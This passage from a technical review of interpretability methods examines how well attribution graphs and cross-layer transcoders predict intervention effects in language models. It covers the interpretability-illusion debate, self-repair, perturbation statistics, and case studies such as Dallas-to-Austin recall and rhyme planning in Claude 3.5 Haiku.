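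Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Real inputs make a layer's activations vary along certain directions, and there is no reason to expect these directions to avoid the dimensions that the next step ignores. A good representation can therefore have a disconnected part. They regard the findings as facts about distributed representations, which interpretability methods ought to discover.

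The diagnosis can misfire, as it does for $h_3$ in the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The connected part of $h_3$ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8, so the direction loses 80% of its effect and looks like an illusion.

This calculation leaves the connected part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line that it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but with rescaling the output is 5 and the discrepancy disappears. The test still fails, though, because the toy network has a single output. The connected parts of $h_3$ and of the illusory direction therefore lie along the same line, and both directions now pass. Without rescaling, the illusory direction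 keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one only 20%. So Wu and colleagues seem right that the test can't identify the faithful direction in this example, although not quite for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer can make the two directions swap roles. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

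Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that removing 50% of a preference can mean lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's preference on this task is much stronger, averaging about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of a preference that size, measured in logits, lowers it to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change for one direction in one MLP. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure on similar grounds, arguing that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal and that three such contributions would be enough to change the answer.

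Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also got about 4% for the MLP against 70% for the residual stream, so both groups agree that this MLP carries hardly any of the name-position signal. They disagree about whether to call the 46.7% an illusion or a failed search, but this makes little difference for testing circuits. Either way, someone who saw only that the patch moved the output might have concluded that the MLP held the signal.

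Transcoder features are less exposed to this problem for two reasons. Interventions on them write to the residual stream, after the MLP's output weights, so those weights can't hide a disconnected part. Transcoders are also trained to reproduce the MLP's output, whereas DAS selects a direction because patching it changes the answer. But each transcoder feature reads along its encoder direction and writes along a different decoder direction. If the encoder tracks a signal that the real MLP doesn't use on this prompt, and later layers respond to the decoder direction, swapping in the feature's value from another prompt can produce the expected answer through a link that exists only in the transcoder.

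Another of Wu and colleagues' objections applies to circuit work. For fact recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only implement "return the other prompt's answer", and that it should also work on examples outside its training set. Choosing the layer range or steering factor that gives the largest effect on one prompt is a milder version of the same mistake. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by fixing the direction, layer range or steering factor before testing it on new prompts.

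### Why a failed prediction is ambiguous

A failed prediction does not settle whether the graph is wrong. Suppose the graph shows A contributing to X, but X's probability stays the same when we ablate A. The graph may be wrong, but A could still have contributed to X on the normal run, since there are several ways this can happen without A's removal making a difference.

Later layers may compensate. McGrath and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), called this self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda studied it further in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). McGrath and colleagues use a small causal model to show how hard it can be to recognise. An input $u$ sets a component $x$ equal to $u$, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component that can depend on both $x$ and $u$. There are two simple ways for $y$ to stay the same when we set $x$ to zero. With erasure,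 $f$ always equals $-x$ and cancels it. With self-repair, $f$ is zero as long as $x$ has its normal value and supplies $u$ if it doesn't. For $u = 3$:

| Mechanism | Normal run: x, f, y | After setting x to 0: x, f, y |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3, −3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Self-repair | 3, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 3 |

In both cases $y$ doesn't change and $f$ rises by 3, so we can only tell them apart by looking at the values before the intervention. At that point, $x$ contributes nothing to the output under erasure and all of it under self-repair. McGrath and colleagues report that both patterns describe what they saw in real language models surprisingly well.

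An attribution graph can represent erasure, since the cancelling component is active and would appear as a node with a negative effect. Self-repair is harder to represent because the backup component is inactive on the normal run, and attribution graphs show only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that inactive components could dampen a perturbation this way. A graph can therefore be right about how the model produced its answer and wrong about what would happen without A. Self-repair counts against a claim that removing A would change the answer, but not against a claim that A contributed to X on this prompt.

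The test procedure can also hide some of the network's compensation. MLPs clamped inside the patched range can't compensate, and frozen attention patterns prevent heads from shifting attention to another token that carries the missing information. A successful result under these conditions might disappear if the whole network could respond to the intervention.

Removing a path can also fail to reveal its contribution when another path runs in parallel. If two paths each add 3 to X's logit and X leads the next token by 5, removing either path leaves X as the top answer, while removing both does not. Recording X's logit would reveal the effect of removing one path here. But if either path alone can fully activate a later component, removing one changes nothing downstream, so the logit doesn't reveal the effect either. Ameisen and colleagues warn against treating necessity as the standard because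 a mechanism can matter even when parallel mechanisms make it dispensable.

The ablation may also leave part of the signal in place, in similar features or in the error term. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the prompts. The features also tended to become more specific as the dictionary grew.

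Researchers should derive a separate prediction from each of the three explanations for a failure, because otherwise they could keep the graph whatever happens. If a later component compensates, they should be able to find it, and disabling it together with A should lower X. If there are parallel paths, removing both should have a larger effect than expected from the two separate ablations. If the dictionary split the feature, adding the missing pieces to the supernode should help on new prompts as well as the one that failed.

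Measuring close to the intervention also removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose we ablate A and B's reading falls, but the real MLP in B's layer still writes the same amount along B's decoder direction. Later layers can't have compensated, because they haven't run yet. A parallel input within the same MLP might have compensated, so the result doesn't quite prove that A had no influence, but it does contradict the response that the local replacement model predicts for this edge.

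### How independent is the test?

The transcoder provides both the graph and the directions and activations used to test it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that this makes the test only partly circular. The test is still partly independent of the transcoder because a transcoder that misrepresented the computation behind the swap from Texas to California would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original network's output.

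This seems right, but the independence covers only the output. Claims about features between the intervention and the output depend on the transcoder's encoders, and such readings can be misleading, as the near-guaranteed fall in B shows. A successful test also doesn't show that the dictionary divided up the computation in the only sensible way, since another dictionary might contain different features that pass equally well.

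The labels have even less support. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that is active for prompts about Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for that group of three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Getting "Sacramento" after a swap shows that the two directions help determine which capital the model names, but the result fits both "Texas" and, say, "a place whose capital is Austin". To separate these, one could make the same swap in a question about Texas unrelated to its capital. If the direction represents the state, the answer should change to the one for California.

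The more general problem is underdetermination, which means that the same evidence can fit more than one mechanism. Šekrst and Geld raise it for output matching, where two mechanisms that always give the same output count as equally faithful. Interventions help because they reveal how the mechanisms behave in situations that ordinary prompts don't produce, but two mechanisms might still agree on every intervention anyone has tried. Wu and colleagues account for this by calling a proposed algorithm faithful only under the set of interventions performed, even when it predicts the result of every swap.

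In practice, that set is small, and so is the set of rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, notes that researchers usually test a proposed algorithm on randomly sampled inputs because checking every input is often impractical. They have also proposed only a few candidate algorithms by hand, out of a vast space of possible ones. A good score shows that an explanation passed these tests, but there may be a better one that nobody has proposed. An intervention is therefore most useful when two specific explanations predict different results, as with the two models in the toy chain.

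### What each outcome supports

How strongly a result supports a claim depends on whether the claim concerns one feature, one edge, a path or the whole graph. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks represent features, draws a related distinction between "causal deployment" and "mechanistic faithfulness". Causal deployment means that intervening on a feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the account to predict internal and behavioural results that it was not fitted to. The table applies this distinction to attribution graphs, assuming that the original model's own layers run after the intervention and that an appropriate matched control does not produce the same result.

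| Outcome in the original model | Node | Edge | Path | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on an inactive feature raises the predicted token | It can affect the output | No specific support | No specific support | None |
| Ablating an active feature lowers the token's logit | It probably contributes on this prompt, if the real MLP wrote about the estimated amount | No specific support, since the effect could take any route | Weak support | Very little |
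| The next feature's reading falls by the edge weight | None | Almost none, since the result is nearly guaranteed | None | None |
| The real MLP in the next feature's layer writes less along that feature's decoder direction, as predicted | Some support for its role as an input | Direct support | Support for one step | Very little |
| Later features and the output change by the predicted amounts, beyond what direct edges explain | Support for its role on this prompt | Joint support for the edges involved | Good support | Support for the tested part only |
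| The next MLP responds as predicted, but the output stays the same | Undecided | Still supported | Undecided until tests for compensation and parallel paths | The prediction about removal fails, but the account of the normal run may survive |
| The next MLP does not respond | It may act by another route | Contradicted, unless another input to that MLP makes up for the loss | Contradicted at that step, with the same exception | One error, whose importance depends on the path |
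| Predictions hold for many features and paths chosen without looking at the results | Support for typical nodes | Support for typical edges | Support for typical paths | Support within the range of prompts and strengths tested |

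## How well do attribution graphs predict intervention effects in general?

Attribution graphs predict fairly well which features will matter when researchers ablate them, but they predict the size of the effects poorly once a change has passed through several layers. Most of the evidence comes from three tests that Ameisen and colleagues ran on their 18-layer model. The tests cover large numbers of features, not just those in an interesting path.

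### Turning a graph into a prediction

An edge gives only a direct effect, so a prediction about distant nodes has to add up the longer paths as well. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a score called influence. They replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total going into the same node, so that each edge becomes a share of its target's input. With $S$ for the matrix of shares and $I$ for the identity matrix, the influence of every node on every other node is

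$$S + S^2 + S^3 + \dots = (I - S)^{-1} - I$$

The term $S$ covers direct edges, $S^2$ covers two-step paths, and so on. In the toy chain from A to B to C, A supplies 2 of B's 3 units and B supplies 1.2 of C's 2 units. A's influence on C is therefore 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4. The graph also implies that C would fall from 2 to 1.2 without A, a 40% drop, so here the influence score equals the predicted relative effect.

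Influence no longer matches the effect of ablation when some paths are negative. Suppose A also drives a feature D that subtracts 0.8 from C, and other sources raise C back to 2. Ablating A now removes both the 0.8 that reached C through B and the −0.8 from D, so C doesn't change. But A's influence on C is 0.44, slightly higher than before, because taking absolute values makes the two paths add instead of cancel. The graph correctly predicts no effect if the signs are kept, so a test of influence scores can fail even when the graph is right.

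### Ablating every feature

Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in turn with constrained patching, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the ablation. They repeated this for several patching ranges. Then they checked how well a feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence on the output each predicted the ablation effect. Influence had the highest correlation with the effect (on logarithmic scales), followed by the direct edge and then activation.

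Influence's lead over direct edges is the most informative part of this result. Direct effects are nearly guaranteed to appear when attention is frozen, but influence could only do better if the graph's longer paths also contained real information about the original model. The result also supports researchers' practice of using influence to decide which nodes to keep when pruning graphs.

However, KL divergence has no sign and doesn't show which tokens changed. A graph that shows a feature promoting "DAG" would score just as well if the feature actually suppressed "DAG" by a similar amount. The competing predictors are also quite weak. A harder comparison would use gradients that run through the original model's MLPs. Hanna and colleagues describe gradient-based estimates of feature importance as faster than ablating each feature, but lower in quality. If these gradients ranked features as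 well as influence does, the graph would add little to this prediction.

A second set of ablations measured the effects of features on each other. Ameisen and colleagues ablated a feature in layer $i$, using constrained patching from layer $i$ to layer $i+2$, and recorded how much the activation of each downstream feature changed as a fraction of its normal value. They compared the absolute size of this change with the influence score for the same pair. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. In the three prompts they plotted, relatively few pairs had a large influence score and no ablation effect, or the reverse.

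A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. So 0.72 means that pairs with higher influence scores usually show larger effects, but it isn't evidence that the predicted sizes are right. The correlation would be the same if every prediction were ten times too large. Because both quantities are unsigned, it would also be the same if a feature excited its target where the graph shows inhibition.

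The choice of patching range also affects the figure. Constrained patching fixes the MLP outputs in layers $i$ to $i+2$, so no free MLP lies between the ablated feature and any target up to layer $i+3$. The measured changes in those targets come entirely from direct edges, which agree by construction. The model's CLT has 17 layers, and 45 of the 136 pairs of different layers, or about a third, are at most three layers apart. The share of feature pairs may be higher or lower because active features are spread unevenly across layers. Some of the change in more distant targets also comes through direct edges.

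But the same choice can also lower the correlation, because influence includes indirect paths inside the patched range, and patching blocks them. Cancelling paths, as in the example with feature D, lower it as well. It is therefore hard to tell whether 0.72 overstates or understates the graph's accuracy. Reporting signed predictions separately for each distance between layers, with the direct edges subtracted, would make this much clearer than one average does.

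### The same perturbation in both models

The third test doesn't use the influence score and instead compares the local replacement model directly with the original. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns in both models and made the same change at one token in each. For each model, they subtracted the normal activations from the changed ones, then compared the two differences layer by layer. Features that were inactive on the normal run could become active in the replacement model.

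The researchers tried three kinds of change: adding a random direction, adding a feature's encoder direction, and altering an upstream feature. They consider altering an upstream feature the most realistic. A random direction may fall mostly in dimensions the model hardly uses, while encoder directions are the directions the replacement model is most sensitive to.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two models' responses was about 0.8 and the normalized mean squared error about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths. If $c$ is the cosine similarity, $r$ is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the real one, and we normalize by the squared length of the real change, then the error for a single perturbation is

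$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

The table gives the error for a prediction of the right length ($r = 1$) and for one that is twice the right length ($r = 2$). The last column gives the chance that the predicted and actual changes have the same sign along a randomly chosen direction.

| Cosine similarity | Error, right length | Error, twice too long | Same sign on a random reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
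| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 63% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 50% |

The reported figures of 0.8 and 0.4 match the second row. This suggests that one layer later the predicted change has roughly the right length and most of the error is in its direction. However, averages need not obey the formula exactly, and a prediction 40% too short would give the same error. The figure of 0.8 also seems to be at the high end, since Ameisen and colleagues found values of around 0.6 to 0.8 for their largest CLT across different starting layers and kinds of perturbation.

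Predicting no change gives an error of exactly 1. An error of 0.4 is clearly better, but it is still large for a single layer.

Some of the agreement may come from the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, which carry a perturbation forward in the same way in both models, rather than from the transcoder. Only the MLPs' responses can differ. Suppose we add a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, and the original MLP responds by adding a vector of length 0.75 at a right angle to it. A replacement that didn't respond at all would still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.36 when we compare the two residual streams. How much this matters depends on which activations we compare, but the model with all its MLP outputs held fixed would be a useful baseline.

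Predictions match the measured effects less well in later layers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the predicted direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, while errors in its magnitude can become catastrophic. They suspect the cause is normalization, the step in which the model rescales its activations. When a perturbation makes the residual stream vector longer, the original model divides by a larger number, which dampens the change. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so it doesn't dampen the change in this way.

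If that is right, part of the failure comes from how researchers build the local replacement model, and better features would not fix that part. Recomputing the divisor would improve the predicted magnitudes, but the model would no longer be linear between features, and the edges would no longer add up to each feature's input. In any case, a graph's numbers are a poor guide to the size of distant effects. By the formula above, a prediction is worse than predicting no change when $r$ exceeds $2c$. At a cosine similarity of 0.4, this happens when the predicted change is more than 80% as long as the real one.

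Ameisen and colleagues write that, ideally, one could accurately predict how perturbing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. They conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream.

All of these measurements come from the 18-layer model. Many of the best-known graphs describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose CLT reconstructs activations less accurately. The perturbation results might be worse for Haiku, but this would need its own test.

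### Dictionary type and size

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives much better-looking graphs than a per-layer transcoder (PLT), but its responses to perturbations are hardly more faithful. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two had broadly similar cosine similarities. The PLT had a lower normalized error one layer after the perturbation, but errors in the largest PLTs accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

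They suggest that error may accumulate more slowly in the CLT because its features can write directly to distant layers, which makes its paths shorter. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLT. It is a little surprising that this difference gives only a slight advantage. Perhaps the shortcuts avoid some accumulated error but add errors of their own, because the original model's computation has to pass through the intermediate layers.

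Making the CLT's dictionary larger didn't help either. Predictions of the direction of changes were largely as accurate across CLT sizes, with signs of a slight decline in the largest ones, and errors in magnitude were worse for larger CLTs. Yet larger CLTs reconstructed activations better, and their features were more interpretable by automated measures. One possible reason, which Ameisen and colleagues did not test, is that a larger dictionary has more room for shortcut features like the one in Olah's toy example.

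CLTs do have a clear advantage over PLTs at imitating outputs. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026), Tsui, Talreja and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on ESM2-8M, a six-layer model of protein sequences. They used each model's final MLP output to classify whether a protein belongs to a given family. The average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.92 for the original model, 0.82 for the CLT and 0.50 for the PLT. The two transcoders were much closer at predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, with rank correlations of 0.41 for the CLT and 0.38 for the PLT, compared with 0.50 for the original model.

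To get these results, Tsui and colleagues held the attention outputs at the original model's values. When they let reconstruction errors pass through attention as well, performance fell substantially. They also used the circuits to design proteins, and the CLT beat the PLT in 71% of comparisons. However, they clamped the features inside the replacement model and read the designs from its output, so the design results don't test whether ESM2 works the same way.

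Mao and colleagues conclude more from output agreement than it can support. They found no circuit for extracting facts in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, and they argue that poor transcoders can't be the reason, because the replacement model chose the same top token as the original in 98.7% of cases. To rule out poor transcoders, they would also need to compare how the two models respond to perturbations.

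### Why the case studies look better than the averages

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay over layers seems at odds with their mostly successful case studies, and they suspect that several factors together explain the difference. Elsewhere, they call the validation in those studies "very coarse" because it usually relies on whole supernodes, the direction of the effects and the most effective layer range.

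Each of these choices makes success more likely. The table above shows that even at a cosine similarity of 0.4, the two models would agree on the direction of a randomly chosen reading 63% of the time. Case studies look at the largest predicted effects, where agreement should be more common. Errors in magnitude don't affect a test of direction.

Grouping features into supernodes can make predictions more accurate because the features' errors partly cancel. Suppose six features each have the same true effect on a target, and each prediction has an independent error about as large as that effect. The total effect is six times that of one feature, but the total error is typically only about 2.4 times as large, so the group's prediction is off by about 40% instead of 100%. This only works if the errors are independent, which may not be true for features that one dictionary learned together.

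The choice of prompts also affects the apparent success rate. Shi and colleagues report that the Claude 3.5 Haiku researchers judged their graphs to give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Choosing those prompts for case studies is reasonable if the aim is to learn something about the model, but the success rate on them can't be taken as the rate for attribution graphs in general.

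The case studies and the averages are compatible because a graph can correctly predict that suppressing one group of features will suppress another, even if it is wrong about the size of most individual effects and the direction of some.

### Later measurements

Few tests in later work compare the predicted and actual effects of interventions across a whole set of features. One appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of early results that its researchers ask readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. CLT features can have similar top-activating texts and promote similar tokens, but have different effects when steered. The test checks whether the features' connections reveal which one will work when steered.

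In a test described by Shi and colleagues, a language model received ten groups of three to five similar features and had to pick the one that steers a given prompt. The score is the normalized rank of the right feature, which is 0 if the model always ranks it first and averages 0.5 under random guessing.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 0.457 |
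| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, which suggests that the connections contain causal information missing from the usual labels. The texts alone did little better than guessing, as expected, since each group consisted of features with similar texts. But even with all three kinds of information, the language model's score was only 29% of the way from random guessing to a perfect ranking. The sample is also very small. Ranking ten such groups once each at random would give an average score with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so 0.355 is only slightly more than one standard deviation better than chance. The result is encouraging but needs repeating with many more groups.

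*Circuit-Diff* (2026) instead tests whether graph scores reveal changes to the original model's weights. In each of 20 trials, the researchers edited one fact with MEMIT, a method for writing new facts into a model's weights. They then drew graphs of the edited model with a CLT trained on the unedited one. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. Training the CLT further on the edited model's activations, using general wiki text, did not restore the replacement score.

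This is useful because the researchers knew that the mechanism had changed and which fact the change affected. A drop in the replacement score can evidently show that a dictionary no longer fits the model, while completeness is much less sensitive. A high replacement score is weaker evidence that a dictionary does fit. On the prompt about patent examiners, for example, the CLT scored far higher than the PLT, although the two types of dictionary are about equally faithful under perturbation on average.

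### Independent audits

As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues had found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to those for SAEs. The method's own developers measured the 0.72 figure and the layer-by-layer results on a model that outsiders can't use. They reported both favourable and unfavourable results, but nobody seems to have checked either independently.

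Results with SAEs are a good reason to want such an audit. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values scored about as well as trained SAEs on several standard measures. For transcoders, they propose testing whether the learned directions predict intervention effects better than a random replacement when both have the same reconstruction quality and treat attention and error nodes the same way. If the random replacement predicted the effects just as well, the features the transcoder had learned would contribute little to the graph's predictive success.

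The compute needed to train a CLT is no longer much of an obstacle for small models. *CLT-Forge* reports training one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, and the circuit-tracer library already includes constrained patching. An outside group could repeat the feature-to-feature ablations on this open model, keep the signs of the effects, and report separately the pairs with at least one free MLP between them.

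## Which circuit accounts have interventions on the original model supported?

Interventions have supported accounts of how models recall facts, add numbers, find antonyms and write rhymes. The support is strongest where the account includes an intermediate result, such as "Texas", and a test shows that later layers use it. Support is weaker for how the model computes that result. Most of these tests used one prompt or a handful, so they show that a mechanism exists in some context but not how common it is.

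### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their graph, Dallas features excite Texas features, and features for the word "capital" excite "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". They conclude that the model works out the state first, but also uses a shortcut to the answer in parallel.

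To test this, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time by clamping it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed the Texas features. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give completions that weren't capitals.

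Changes in the model's answers are better evidence than changes in feature readings, because direct edges are nearly certain to pass a test based on readings. A missing edge is just as easy to confirm this way, since inhibiting the Dallas features can't directly change the "say a capital" reading if the two sets of features barely overlap. Lindsey and colleagues also treat effects on the model's output as the most important validation.

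The swap from Texas to California tests a more specific prediction, and it changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers took the California features from a second graph, for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They made similar swaps with other places, and places that weren't US states needed larger injections to change the answer. Raising the strength until the answer changes makes a swap less likely to fail, but extra strength alone is unlikely to produce the right capital.

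The California features might instead promote "Sacramento" directly, whatever the question. The inhibition results count against this somewhat, because the answer also depends on the "capital" features. A better test would insert the California features while inhibiting "say a capital". If the graph is right, the model should then name something Californian that isn't the capital.

The swap also can't show how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer. The word "Dallas" stays in the prompt, so any shortcut from it to "Austin" remains, and the California features only have to outweigh it. The same uncertainty applies to the open model Gemma-2 2B, whose two-step circuit looks similar to Claude's, according to Hanna and Ameisen. When Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to make a strong Texas-to-California swap, "Austin" still had a probability of 0.087. This remaining probability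 might come from a shortcut or from information about Texas that the chosen features didn't capture.

### Two paths to "basketball"

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including basketball and football. A parallel path runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

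Ablating either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" features, which lie between the "Michael Jordan" supernode and the answer, also had a large effect. These results are consistent with two paths that contribute separately to the answer. But the researchers held attention patterns fixed, so neither path could have affected the other by changing where the model attends.

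The "Michael Jordan" supernode is also broader than its name suggests. It includes features for "Michael" and for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ablating it may therefore remove other information too.

The graph predicts that the "basketball" logit will fall whether we ablate the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features, so that fall alone can't distinguish the roles of the two paths. Measuring the "football" logit as well would be more informative. If the graph is right, ablating the "sport" features should lower both logits, while ablating the "Michael Jordan" features should lower "basketball" and raise "football".

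### Addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95. According to the graph, one path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 excite a lookup feature, "_6 + _9", which excites features for a sum ending in 5. Less precise paths estimate the sum at about 92. The last layers combine this estimate with the ending of 5 to give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues set each supernode to −1 times its normal value. Suppressing the last-digit features of either input suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the imprecise features for either input had the opposite effect. The main claim drawn from the graph is that the two paths are separate, and the model's answers are consistent with this. With the "_6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with the "_9" features suppressed, it answered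 91. Both answers have the wrong last digit but are still close to 92.

The new digits are weak evidence that the model used the remaining digit twice. That would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing "_9" should then give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such matches. If each intervention replaced the 5 with one of the other nine digits at random, this explanation would still match at least one of the two results with probability $1 - (8/9)^2$, or about 21%.

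Suppressing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5, and suppressing the feature for a sum ending in 95 spread them over a wider band. This is roughly what we would expect if the model still represented the size of the sum but had lost the exact digit. It doesn't settle whether lookup features are the right description of how the original network represents numbers, and there is other evidence against that description.

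A more convincing result comes from a prompt that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature is also active in some academic citations. In one of these, for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

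Here the account predicts the exact digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, and most of the change came through the sum and output features that respond to it. Interventions nearly guarantee direct effects, so this indirect effect is better evidence about the original model's later layers than a large direct effect would have been, although it comes from only one citation.

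### Antonyms and languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku can name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and Lindsey and colleagues found similar circuits for all three. In each graph, language-independent features represent the operation (finding an antonym) and the operand ("small"), while other features track which language the answer should be in.

They tested each part separately:

- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the right language. This took six times the features' activation on the English prompt.
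- Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features, also from an English prompt, made it give an antonym of "hot" in the right language.
- Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning.

The first two tests provide stronger evidence than a single swap because the researchers found the features on an English prompt and then used them on French and Chinese prompts. A feature that only promoted an English word would have failed on those prompts. The results therefore support the view that the model's representations of both the operation and the operand are shared across the three languages.

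The interventions don't support every edge in the graph, however. The antonym features seem to affect "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs leave out. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their method. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. A feature's absence from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

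In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined the same question in much smaller models that they trained themselves. They used five languages, varied the share of English in the training text from 20% to 90%, and also trained one model without any English. In their 12-layer models, the middle layers shared features across languages regardless of the mixture, which suggests that the shared representation isn't a form of English.

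Their graphs also contain a small set of frequently active features in the last layers that help determine the output language. Harrasse and colleagues changed the output language by suppressing these features for one language and substituting another's. This confirms that the features can control the language, but features this close to the output can promote French words, for example, without relying much on the rest of the network. Changing Claude's language features is a harder test because they are in the first few layers, and later layers still have to produce the right word in the new language.

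### Rhyme planning in Claude

One of these accounts is that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed "rabbit" and "habit" features already active on the newline token between the two lines. Rhyming features on the token "it" activated these features, which in turn promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing the last word only on reaching it.

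The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, repeating the intervention at each token in turn. It affected the final word only when they made it at the newline. This is a useful control because only the position changes. If the "green" feature simply promoted the word "green" wherever they added it, adding it just before the last word should have worked at least as well.

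They also found that the plan affects the words leading up to the final one. The "rabbit" features contribute to the choice of "like" in the middle of the line by exciting other features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. For each experiment, they sampled the whole line 500 times to estimate the probabilities of different final words, and the sampled lines changed structure to reach the new word.

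To test this on other poems, they injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem about moonlight whose second line had ended in "night" instead ended with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." If they tried both words in every poem, 70% means 35 successes out of 50, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The reported rate may be slightly too high, since one of the "rabbit" lines they show among their successes ends in "hare".

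The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan the researchers inserted, not how often it plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the CLT missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. If the same was true of the 25 poems, some of the successes must have come from poems where they would have found no plan, because succeeding in all the others would give only about 50%. The evidence that Claude uses a plan of its own comes mainly from suppressing features that were already active, and the detailed results from those experiments are for the "rabbit" poem.

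Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, points out further gaps in the original experiment. The position test used one poem, and the researchers did not report a numerical steering strength or the probability of the new word without steering. He tried a similar test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. He considers this a limit on how far the original finding generalizes, not a refutation, because Claude is far larger and he chose features differently. The result shows that a feature can have a large effect at the newline without acting as a plan for the end of the line.

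### Planning across model sizes

Hanna and Ameisen set a clearer standard for what counts as planning. They require an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

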